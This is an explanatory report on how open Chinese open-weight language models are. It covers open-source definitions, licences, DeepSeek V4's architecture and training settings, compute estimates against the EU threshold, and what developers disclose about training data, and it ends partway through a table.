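# How Open Are Chinese Open-Weight Language Models? Architecture, Training Disclosures and Withheld Data

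## What does a Chinese laboratory release when it opens a model?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight language model, which are the numbers it learned in training. With enough hardware, they can then run the model without its maker's servers, and can alter it. Meta helped make the practice popular with its Llama models in 2023, and DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, drew wide attention to Chinese open-weight models with R1 in early 2025, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Chinese models have since overtaken American ones, with 41 percent of worldwide downloads in the spring 2026 report of Hugging Face, the main website for posting and downloading weights, according to Lv (2026), in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*.

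The weights usually come with a technical report, the developer's paper describing the model. These reports describe the architecture in detail but barely cover the training data, so an outsider can have a complete working model without knowing what it was trained on.

### From corpus to weights

To make a language model, a developer first collects a corpus of text, much of it from the web, and removes what looks like junk or duplication. The developer also chooses the data mixture, which is how much of each source to keep and how often to repeat it. A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reports that Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a Singaporean model built on Alibaba's Qwen, was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens.

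The developer also chooses an architecture, meaning the layers that tokens pass through and the rules for moving information between them. People set these rules before training, which then produces the weights (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*). The largest Chinese models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters (all the weights) and its active parameters (those used for any one token). The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B gives both, 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active.

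The weights start as random numbers. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model processes the corpus and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log *p*(next token) over trillions of positions. The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

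Post-training turns the base model into an assistant people can use. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a test or satisfy a grader. Developers often also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Users who download the finished assistant get the weights that result from post-training.

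A training run also involves code for filtering the data, for training, for running the finished model (inference code) and for testing it. It uses settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each correction moves the weights. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at points along the way, and the optimizer state, which holds running averages that the training program needs to resume exactly where it stopped. Logs record how the error fell and where the run went wrong. A developer could publish any of this. According to Glonce (2026), a daily digest of AI news, the European consortium OpenEuroLLM has just released checkpoints, training data, code and logs for a base model called Prelude 9B.

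### Running, modifying, repeating

How much of this an outsider needs depends on what the outsider wants to do.

| Item | To run the model | To modify it | To repeat its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and configuration | needed | needed | needed |
| Tokenizer | needed | needed | needed |
| Final weights | needed | needed | only to compare results |
| Inference code | needed | needed | only to test the result |
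| Base-model weights | no | useful for a fresh post-training | only to compare results |
| Training code | no | the user's own will do | needed |
| Training settings | no | useful | needed |
| Pre-training corpus and mixture | no | only to change what went in | needed |
| Post-training data and rewards | no | only to change what went in | needed |
| Checkpoints, optimizer state, logs | no | sometimes useful | useful for checking progress |
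| Evaluation code | no | useful | useful for comparing scores |

Chinese releases serve the first purpose well. When Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, posted its Kimi K3 in July 2026, the download was 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). That is about four and a half bits per weight, so users get the weights in compressed form. The page also includes ready-made commands for several standard inference programs. Hardware is the obstacle, since few people own machines that can hold such a file in memory.

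Modifying a model by fine-tuning takes little more than the published weights, which users continue training on their own examples. According to People's Daily, the display-panel maker BOE built its factory model this way, combining domestic open models with data from its production lines. But someone might instead want the model that would have resulted if the developer had left out a particular source, such as a set of pirated books or a batch of exam questions. Fine-tuning can counteract what the model learned from the corpus, but it can't produce that model. Producing it requires the corpus, the code and the money to train again.

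### Open weights and open source

"Open source" has a settled meaning in software, where it requires a program to come with its source code in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it. A language model has no exact counterpart to source code. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the software definition, published a definition for AI. Under this definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. To make that possible, developers must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information".

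For data information, the definition requires developers to supply "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system" for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. They must describe all the data, including any they cannot share, with its origin and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. They must also list where to get any data that is public or for sale. They do not have to release the data itself, as BigDATAwire (2024) noted when the definition came out. The same rule applies to the parts of a system, so weights count as "open source weights" only if the data information and the code behind them are released too.

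Critics think this far too weak. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports their view that a model is not open source unless its data is fully public, and that withholding data harms reproducibility, transparency and security. The criticism has some merit, because nobody can search a description to find out whether a given book, test question or malicious web page was in the corpus. The definition also offers no measure of "sufficiently detailed" or "substantially equivalent", so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a release passes.

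The Initiative's defence is partly legal. European exceptions for text and data mining permit training on copyrighted material but not passing it on, as All Things Open explained, so a duty to publish training data could force developers to break copyright law. Medical records raise the same difficulty. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a strict rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. The defence is also practical. Volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the code for training and data processing more important than the data for modifying a system. This judgement was not based on an experiment, and it applies only to modifying a system. The Initiative concedes the critics' point about studying one, calling open data "the best way to enable users to study the system".

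The *Answers* are stricter than the definition they explain. They sort training data into four classes. Data that the developer may lawfully reshare "must be shared", which the definition does not state explicitly. The developer must say where to get public data and data on sale. It must describe unshareable data well enough that, for instance, a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

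This dispute hardly matters yet for the Chinese models, because they fall short of the weaker standard too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the definition requires. The legal argument doesn't help here, since it defends withholding the data and the definition requires only a description. The shortfall isn't unique to China. When the Initiative's volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Elon Musk's Grok failed. The models that passed were Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, which came mostly from non-profit and research groups.

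In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) draws the line in much the same place, grouping Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM with Llama as open weights and keeping "open source" for models that come with training data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron models sit in between, with much of their data public but not all. The clearest name for the most open models is "fully open", a stricter condition than the Initiative's that requires releasing the weights, training data, training code and settings so that others could repeat the training.

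The difference matters to scientists because many of them use open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for language models that researchers had used. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44 percent used an open-weight one, and Qwen alone accounted for 22 percent. Dunivin warns against interpreting the growth in open-weight use as a turn to open science, because it follows the supply of good Chinese models.

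### The word in Chinese usage

Chinese writers mostly use "open source" in the looser sense. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote in November 2026 that for AI models, unlike traditional software, the term primarily refers to open weights. Lv, writing for the Shanghai news service Yicai, distinguishes open weights from "fully open-source" models, which usually disclose their training data, but calls DeepSeek V4 Pro open-source in the same article. DeepSeek also uses "open-sourcing" on its website to describe releasing its models. Moonshot is more careful, and Willison credits it with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials.

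When a Chinese source calls a model open source, readers can safely assume only that people can download the weights. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that with such models "we might not know what's in there."

### The laboratories in December 2026

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that more than a dozen Chinese organisations release strong models openly, including Tencent, Baidu and the non-profit Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Five organisations matter most for this report.

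- DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026 and the official version of V4 Pro in August. Its newest model is V4.1-Flash, from September, which DeepSeek (2026) describes as a mixture of experts with 552 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active on input and 16 billion on output. An update followed in October, as Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported. A V5 has surfaced only as three identifiers in the company's code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026).
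- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen in many sizes. In August it published Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the first of its top "Max" tier with open weights. Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small model of a new generation, came out at the start of December.
- Moonshot AI followed Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro, whose weights reached Hugging Face in early November, by the account in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). People's Daily calls it the largest open model in the world.
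- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, dates the release of GLM-5.3 to 4 September.
- MiniMax has published a technical report for MiniMax-M4, with 2.74 trillion total and 66 billion active parameters. As of 4 December the weights were still "coming soon", according to Glonce, so M4 is not yet an open-weight model at all.

Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company use the computing capacity of everyone who hosts the model, and spreads its influence further than its own servers could. The company can still sell access itself. This strategy requires that others can run and adapt the model, but not that they can repeat its training.

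### Licences

A licence sets out what users may do with the files. DeepSeek-V4 carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work provided they keep the copyright notice attached. Franzen (2026) reports in VentureBeat's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* that V4.1-Flash has the same terms. When DeepSeek began sending all V4-Pro requests on its own service to V4.1-Flash in September, the licence let anyone with the V4-Pro weights keep running the model.

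Until recently, Chinese laboratories were moving towards such permissive terms. Alibaba had limited two sizes of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek had restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. Meinhardt and colleagues contrast these restrictions with the 2025 releases of Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, another permissive software licence, and R1 under MIT.

Moonshot, by contrast, has since tightened its terms. It released K2 in July 2025 under an MIT licence modified only to require that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue, prominently display the name "Kimi K2". For K3, Moonshot wrote its own licence, which keeps the display rule and adds a clause on "Model as a Service", meaning selling others access to the model in a way that gives them real control over it. A company in that business must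 sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months. The threshold counts revenue from all sources. The blog Interconnected called it "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

Internal use and use through Moonshot's certified partners are exempt from both rules. A large bank could therefore run K3 only for its own staff and owe Moonshot nothing, while a modest-sized cloud company would have to negotiate. Z.ai has also put GLM-5.3 under a licence named after the model.

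These differences matter a great deal to a cloud company, but they don't help anyone find out how the model was made. The K3 licence covers "inference and training code" among other things, but it grants rights only to what Moonshot chooses to supply. The words "training data" appear once, in the definition of Model as a Service, where they seem to mean data that a customer brings for fine-tuning. Moonshot also disclaims any warranty of non-infringement, so it doesn't promise licensees that the model is free of other people's claims. Duties to disclose come from other sources, such as the EU AI Act, which requires a public summary of training content.

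Prelude 9B and Qwen4-35B-A3B were released within days of each other, both under the Apache 2.0 licence. The European consortium behind Prelude published its training data with the weights, while Alibaba does not include training data in its open-weight releases. Users have the same legal rights to both models but can find out much more about what went into Prelude.

Some of the undisclosed information concerns safety. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot said in October it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro. People outside Moonshot can download the model and test how well it hacks, but they cannot inspect the training data to see what the company removed.

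## How much of the architecture and the training recipe is published?

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives equations for every new part of the network, the main dimensions of its layers and most of the numerical settings for pre-training. It omits the training code, the training logs, and the chips, time and money the training took. It describes the training data only in broad categories.

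### How V4 processes a token

V4 is a transformer, like nearly all language models. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. V4-Pro uses 7,168 numbers per token and 61 layers. Every layer has an attention half, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward half, which processes each token on its own.

The feed-forward half is a mixture of experts, each a small network of three weight matrices. Every layer of V4-Pro has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 384 routed experts, of which each token goes through only six. A router scores the routed experts using the numbers that represent the token, and picks the six with the highest scores. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the output of the shared expert. The shared expert can hold what all tokens need, so the routed ones can specialise.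 In the first three layers, the choice of experts is not learned, and a fixed hash function picks them from the token's identity.

If routing sends most tokens to a few experts, the rest learn little. DeepSeek counters this by giving each expert a bias that affects only which experts are selected. The training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones, by 0.001 at a time. A small penalty also discourages extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

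Most of what is new in V4 concerns attention. In ordinary attention, each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving more weight to better matches. It stores the old keys and values in memory, in the KV cache. With a million tokens of context, the cache becomes very large, and each new token requires a million comparisons in every layer. V4 uses two methods to shorten the list of keys each query is compared with.

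Compressed Sparse Attention merges every four tokens into one cache entry, using weights learned in training. A cheap component called the lightning indexer then scores each entry *s* for the current token *t*:

I(t, s) = Σₕ w(t, h) · ReLU( q(t, h) · k(s) )

Here q(t, h) is one of 64 small query vectors that the model computes from the token, k(s) is a short key for the entry, w(t, h) is a weight that also depends on the token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The full attention calculation covers only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries (512 in V4-Flash).

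Heavily Compressed Attention merges 128 tokens into one entry and attends to every entry. With 1,048,576 tokens of context, a sparse layer has 262,144 entries and uses 1,024 of them, while a heavily compressed layer has 8,192 and uses all of them. Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because a token could not otherwise attend to earlier tokens in its own unfinished block. In V4-Pro, the first two layers use heavy compression and the remaining 59 alternate between the two kinds, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

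DeepSeek calculates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 percent as much cache. Hugging Face reports that V4-Pro's accuracy on a test of finding eight similar items in a long text stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but falls to 0.59 at a million. The drop could come from the compression or from too little training on very long texts, and DeepSeek published no experiment that would distinguish the two.

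V4 also changes the connections between layers. Transformers normally add a layer's output to its input, x + F(x), which gives the signal a direct path through the stack. V4 carries four parallel copies of the signal and updates them by the rule

Xₗ₊₁ = Bₗ Xₗ + Cₗ F(Aₗ Xₗ)

where X holds the four copies, A combines them into one input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output back among them, and B is a four-by-four matrix that mixes them. The danger lies in B, because the signal passes through one such matrix after another. If each enlarged the signal by 10 percent, 61 of them would multiply it more than 300 times. DeepSeek found that unconstrained versions often became unstable as layers piled up.

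Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections, the remedy, requires B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1. Such a matrix can average the copies but cannot enlarge the signal. Multiplying two of these matrices gives another of the same kind, so a stack of any depth cannot enlarge the signal either. To enforce the rule, the program makes all entries positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, twenty times.

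V4 inherits a multi-token prediction block from V3. The block sits after the last layer and predicts one token further ahead than the main model does. Its errors count towards the training objective with a weight of 0.3, later 0.1, which gives the model more to learn from at each position. These predictions can also save time when the model is in use, because the main model can check several proposed tokens at once faster than it can generate them one by one. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, DeepSeek added a newer prediction module, DSpark, to the official version in August.

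### Checking the description against the model

The simplest way for outsiders to check this architecture is to add up its parameters. Each expert in V4-Pro has three 7,168 × 3,072 matrices, which hold about 66 million parameters in total. Multiplying by 384 routed experts per layer and 61 layers gives 1.547 trillion, about 97 percent of the stated total.

The 49 billion active parameters can be accounted for too. Each token uses six routed experts and one shared expert per layer. With 66 million parameters per expert and 61 layers, that comes to about 28 billion. Most of the other 21 billion are in attention. V4-Pro has 128 attention heads, each with a 512-number query per token. The matrices that produce these queries and combine the heads' outputs have about 296 million parameters per layer, or 18 billion across all layers. The compressors and indexers add a little over one billion.

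| Part of V4-Pro | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 1,547.4 | 24.2 |
| Shared experts | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Attention, with compressors and indexers | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Input table (one row per vocabulary entry) | 0.9 | one row only |
| Output layer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Routers and connections between layers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | about 1,573 | about 48.8 |

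If the multi-token prediction block has a full set of experts, as V3's did, it would add about 26 billion parameters and bring the total to 1.60 trillion. By the same calculation, 277 billion of V4-Flash's 284 billion parameters are in routed experts.

Running the model is a more demanding test of the published architecture. Every matrix in the download must have the shape that the equations imply, and a mistake in the attention formula would soon turn the output into gibberish. LMSYS (2026), which develops the inference program SGLang, announced its own support for V4 one day after the release, for both reinforcement learning and ordinary use. DeepSeek also published a working implementation and refers readers to it for details that the equations omit.

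None of these checks can confirm how DeepSeek trained the model. For example, the weight tensors would have the same shapes whether it was trained on 20 trillion or 33 trillion tokens.

### Pre-training settings

*DeepSeek-V4* lists these settings for the two models:

| Setting | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Largest batch (tokens per update) | 75.5 million | 94.4 million |
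| Peak learning rate | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Final learning rate | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sequence length | 4K, 16K, 64K, then 1M tokens | 4K, 16K, 64K, then 1M tokens |

DeepSeek used two optimizers, which are rules for converting errors into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts each weight separately, dividing a running average of the weight's gradient (how the error changes with that weight) by a running measure of the gradient's size. DeepSeek kept AdamW for the input table, the output layer and a few small components, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, ε = 10⁻²⁰ and a weight decay of 0.1.

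For everything else it used Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon keeps a running total M of the gradients, with momentum 0.95. Any matrix can be split into U Σ Vᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each independent direction of change. A gradient matrix tends to be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon replaces M with an approximation of U Vᵀ, so that all directions count equally. An exact calculation would be slow, so the program first scales M down and then repeats the step

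M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

ten times. The first eight rounds use coefficients (3.4445, −4.7750, 2.0315), which bring the strengths close to 1 quickly, and the last two use (2, −1.5, 0.5), which settle them there. DeepSeek then scales each update to a typical size of 0.18 so that learning rates suited to AdamW still work.

The learning rate rises for 2,000 steps, stays at its peak for "most of the training", and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. At the largest batch size, training on 33 trillion tokens takes about 350,000 steps.

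The published details are enough for an engineer to set up a similar run, but not to reproduce the original. DeepSeek doesn't say when the learning rate starts to fall, how quickly the batch size grows, or how many tokens the model saw at each sequence length. V4-Flash trained with dense attention for its first trillion tokens, then switched to sparse attention at a sequence length of 64K. DeepSeek says only that the dense stage was longer for V4-Pro. For settings it omits, the report refers readers to those of V3.

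It's also unclear how much each part of the recipe contributes. V4-Flash's base version beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests with fewer than half the parameters. It scores 68.3 to V3.2's 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, an exam across many subjects, but 56.8 to V3.2's 63.9 on the programming test BigCodeBench. DeepSeek credits the architecture, better data and the training method together, but reports no experiment that changes one and holds the others fixed. Someone who copied the published architecture and optimizer but used other data couldn't predict how much of the improvement they would get.

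### Remedies without an explanation

Large training runs sometimes have loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. DeepSeek had notable trouble with them, and going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. Its engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse, and found two remedies.

With Anticipatory Routing, the current weights process the data, but a slightly older copy of the weights decides which experts each token goes to, so a change in the network doesn't immediately change the routing. This slows training by about 20 percent while active, so the program switches it on only after detecting a spike and later switches it off. The second remedy, SwiGLU clamping, caps extreme values inside each expert at 10.

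DeepSeek admits that the principles behind both remedies "remain insufficiently understood", which warns other developers not to assume that they will work on a different model. DeepSeek did not publish the loss curves, the number of spikes or the age of the older weights, which would help developers judge this. The clamping limit is in the model's configuration file, where outsiders can check it.

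### Post-training: specialists, then a merger

DeepSeek first turns its base model into more than ten specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. It trains each specialist on good examples from its field, then applies a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The specialist writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer receives a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. DeepSeek also varies the penalty for long answers between specialists, which gives V4 several levels of reasoning effort.

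When an answer is easy to check, DeepSeek bases the reward on fixed rules or test cases. For other tasks, it writes rubrics and has the model judge its own answers. Reinforcement learning also improves the model's judging. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores with few human labels. However, the model might overlook its own mistakes when judging, and the report has no measurements that would show whether it does.

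The specialists then become teachers for a single student model, in a step called on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer. At every position in it, the program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to each possible next token, and it adjusts the student to reduce the following sum:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

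The sum inside KL runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary, and wᵢ is the weight of each teacher. Because the student's probabilities come first in the formula, the penalty is largest when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a low one. The student also trains on text it generates, including its mistakes, whereas ordinary distillation trains it to imitate the teacher's finished answers. Earlier versions of the method compared probabilities only for the token the student chose, which takes less computation but makes the corrections noisy. DeepSeek compares them across the whole vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens.

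This merger replaced a stage in V3.2 that mixed several kinds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says the merger avoids the loss of ability that is common when developers combine models in other ways, but again publishes no comparison. Post-training also adapts the model to having its expert weights rounded to four bits, the form in which users download them.

According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek's original release contains the weights of a base model and a finished assistant in each of two sizes. Researchers can therefore start their own post-training from the same point as DeepSeek, but they cannot examine the specialists, which the release does not include.

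### What DeepSeek left out

A team that wanted to repeat the training would still lack, besides the data:

- the training code. DeepSeek has published many of the fast low-level routines that it relies on. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, list DeepGEMM, DeepEP, FlashMLA and others. The program that combines them into a training run remains private.
- logs of the loss, and intermediate checkpoints.
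- failed runs and the small experiments that led to the final design.
- the prompts, rubrics and reward rules for reinforcement learning, and the weights wᵢ in the merger.
- the environments in which the model practised agent tasks. DeepSeek describes the system that runs them, which handles hundreds of thousands of isolated sessions at once, but doesn't supply the tasks.
- the hardware, the duration and the cost.

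DeepSeek mentions testing one of its routines on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but never names the chips it used to train V4. The model card (DeepSeek, 2026) doesn't name them either. This omission is politically sensitive because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

In November 2026, Will DePue tried to identify the hardware used for V4-Pro and V4-Flash from their weights, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A model's exact random starting weights depend on the seed and on the chip that generates them, and traces of them survive training. After searching about six trillion combinations, DePue matched V4-Pro to Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 and V4-Flash to its B200 or B300. All four belong to the Blackwell generation, which exporters may not ship to China without an American licence. The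 method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it.

This is strong evidence about which chips produced the starting values. It is a reasonable inference, as Unemployment Labs acknowledges, that the same chips did the training. The method cannot show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them.

### Compute and the European threshold

The published figures do allow an estimate of the computation. In training, each active parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token. Two are a multiplication and an addition when the model makes its prediction, and four come from working out the corrections. For V4-Pro this gives

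6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

The result for V4-Flash is 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The result for V4-Pro is about 3 percent below this threshold. The developer of a model above it must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

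Rounding in the published figures can't close that gap alone, since any values that round to 49 billion and 33 trillion give between 9.5 and 9.95 × 10²⁴. But the formula omits several kinds of work, and the gap is small enough that each could matter.

The formula omits the attention calculation because it counts only multiplications by weights, and attention multiplies queries by cached entries. Based on the published dimensions, each entry a token attends to requires about 262,000 operations per layer. Averaged over a document of 4,096 tokens, this adds roughly 6 percent to the total. Shorter documents add less, and the stages with longer sequences can add more per token. The multi-token prediction block probably adds another 3 or 4 percent, because it has its own experts and attention and uses the output layer a second time. On these rough figures, pre-training alone may have exceeded 10²⁵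 operations.

The Act's recitals also count post-training and synthetic data generation towards the total. DeepSeek gives no post-training figure for V4. *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial summary, puts the post-training of V3.2 at more than 10 percent of its pre-training cost. A similar share would raise V4-Pro's total to about 10.7 × 10²⁴ operations, even before counting the other omissions. Distillation also takes more compute per token than pre-training. For each token, the student uses about two operations per active parameter to generate it, a teacher of the same size uses two to score it, and the update takes six. At that rate, about 600 billion tokens of distillation would use up the whole margin. The reinforcement learning of the specialists and any further training for the August version would add to the total.

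V4-Pro therefore probably exceeds the threshold, though the simplest formula puts it just below. DeepSeek could settle the question with one number.

### The cost of V3 and R1

DeepSeek used to publish such numbers. In its December 2024 report on V3, it said that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a reduced-capability version of an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this came to $5.576 million. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek reported a training cost of $294,000 for R1, the reasoning model built on V3.

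The figure for V3 is plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the same formula it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. That is around 35 percent of an H800's theoretical maximum with 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary for a large run. Unemployment Labs also used the computation to estimate the size of the V3 cluster at 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the disclosed number.

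The dispute was mostly about what the figure measured. DeepSeek had said in the report that the 5.6 million dollars covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips, but many commentators treated it as the price of creating a leading AI model. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about 1.6 billion dollars. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's spending as a company was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. The figure for R1 is narrower still because it leaves out the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on.

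Both sides could be right, because the final training run can be cheap even if the research leading up to it was expensive. How much another team would have to spend depends on how much of that research it can skip. It might spend close to the cost of the final run if it had the code, data and settings, but with only a technical report it would have to pay to repeat many of the failed experiments.

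The six-operations formula implies that V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as V3. Unemployment Labs estimates that the run needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 chips. Buying 2,000 to 2,500 chips would cost $140 million to $175 million at its assumed price of $70,000 each. This purchase price can't be compared directly with the rental cost of V3. The chip estimate also depends on the compute formula and an assumed efficiency of 35 percent.

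## What do the developers say about their training data, and why is the rest withheld?

DeepSeek's 58-page report on V4 describes the training corpus in two paragraphs, about 230 words in all. The chapters on architecture and on infrastructure (the software for training and running the model) take up about nine pages each. V4's training data builds on V3's, so readers who want to learn more about the corpus have to look at what DeepSeek disclosed about its earlier models.

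### V3 and its 14.8 trillion tokens

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the contents of the training corpus in one paragraph. The corpus contains 14.8 trillion tokens. Compared with V2's corpus, it has a higher proportion of mathematics and programming, covers more languages besides English and Chinese, and has less redundant text. DeepSeek doesn't give the proportions for either corpus or name any sources.

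DeepSeek gave more detail about how it fed the text to the model than about the text itself. It rearranged one document in ten so that the model saw the beginning and the end first and then had to predict the middle, which is good practice for completing code. It also gave the learning rate for every stage of training, including the last 167 billion tokens. Another developer could apply these methods to a different corpus, but they don't help anyone work out what was in DeepSeek's.

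DeepSeek fine-tuned on 1.5 million examples and named the models that helped write them. For mathematics, competitive programming and logic, an internal version of R1 first wrote answers that were accurate but long-winded. DeepSeek used these to train specialist models that gave shorter answers, then kept the best of the shorter answers. V2.5 wrote the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them.

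DeepSeek released the downloadable version of R1 a month later. It started from V3's base model and reused part of V3's fine-tuning data, so each model was trained partly on data from a version of the other.

### What peer review added

DeepSeek described R1 in a January 2025 preprint and published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* that September. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The referees prompted DeepSeek to clarify what kinds of data it had used. DeepSeek released samples of the data with the weights, but not the full training set (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

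DeepSeek made its most specific statement about V3's corpus in the supplement to the paper. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, quotes it at length in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. DeepSeek wrote that for V3's base model "we exclusively use plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic (model-generated) data. However, it had noticed that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek added that it had not intentionally included OpenAI's output in the last phase of pre-training, and that all the data in this phase came from web crawls.

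DeepSeek's statement leaves the source of V3's code unclear. V3's report stresses programming text, but code repositories are not e-books or, in the usual sense, web pages. DeepSeek may count a file on GitHub as a web page. The statement also gives no count of the pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so "significant" could mean thousands of pages or many millions. It covers only pre-training, and DeepSeek had already said that V3's fine-tuning data was largely synthetic.

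DeepSeek was responding to reports that it had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, which it denies. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggest DeepSeek's recipe is good enough without such data. Those attempts can't show whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs.

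On post-training, the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is far more open than anything DeepSeek has published about a pre-training corpus. It gives these figures:

| Domain | Prompts for reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning examples | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 17,000 | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science (multiple choice in reinforcement learning) | 22,000 | 10,124 | 4,929 |
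| Logic | 15,000 | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 66,000 | 177,812 | 1,420 |

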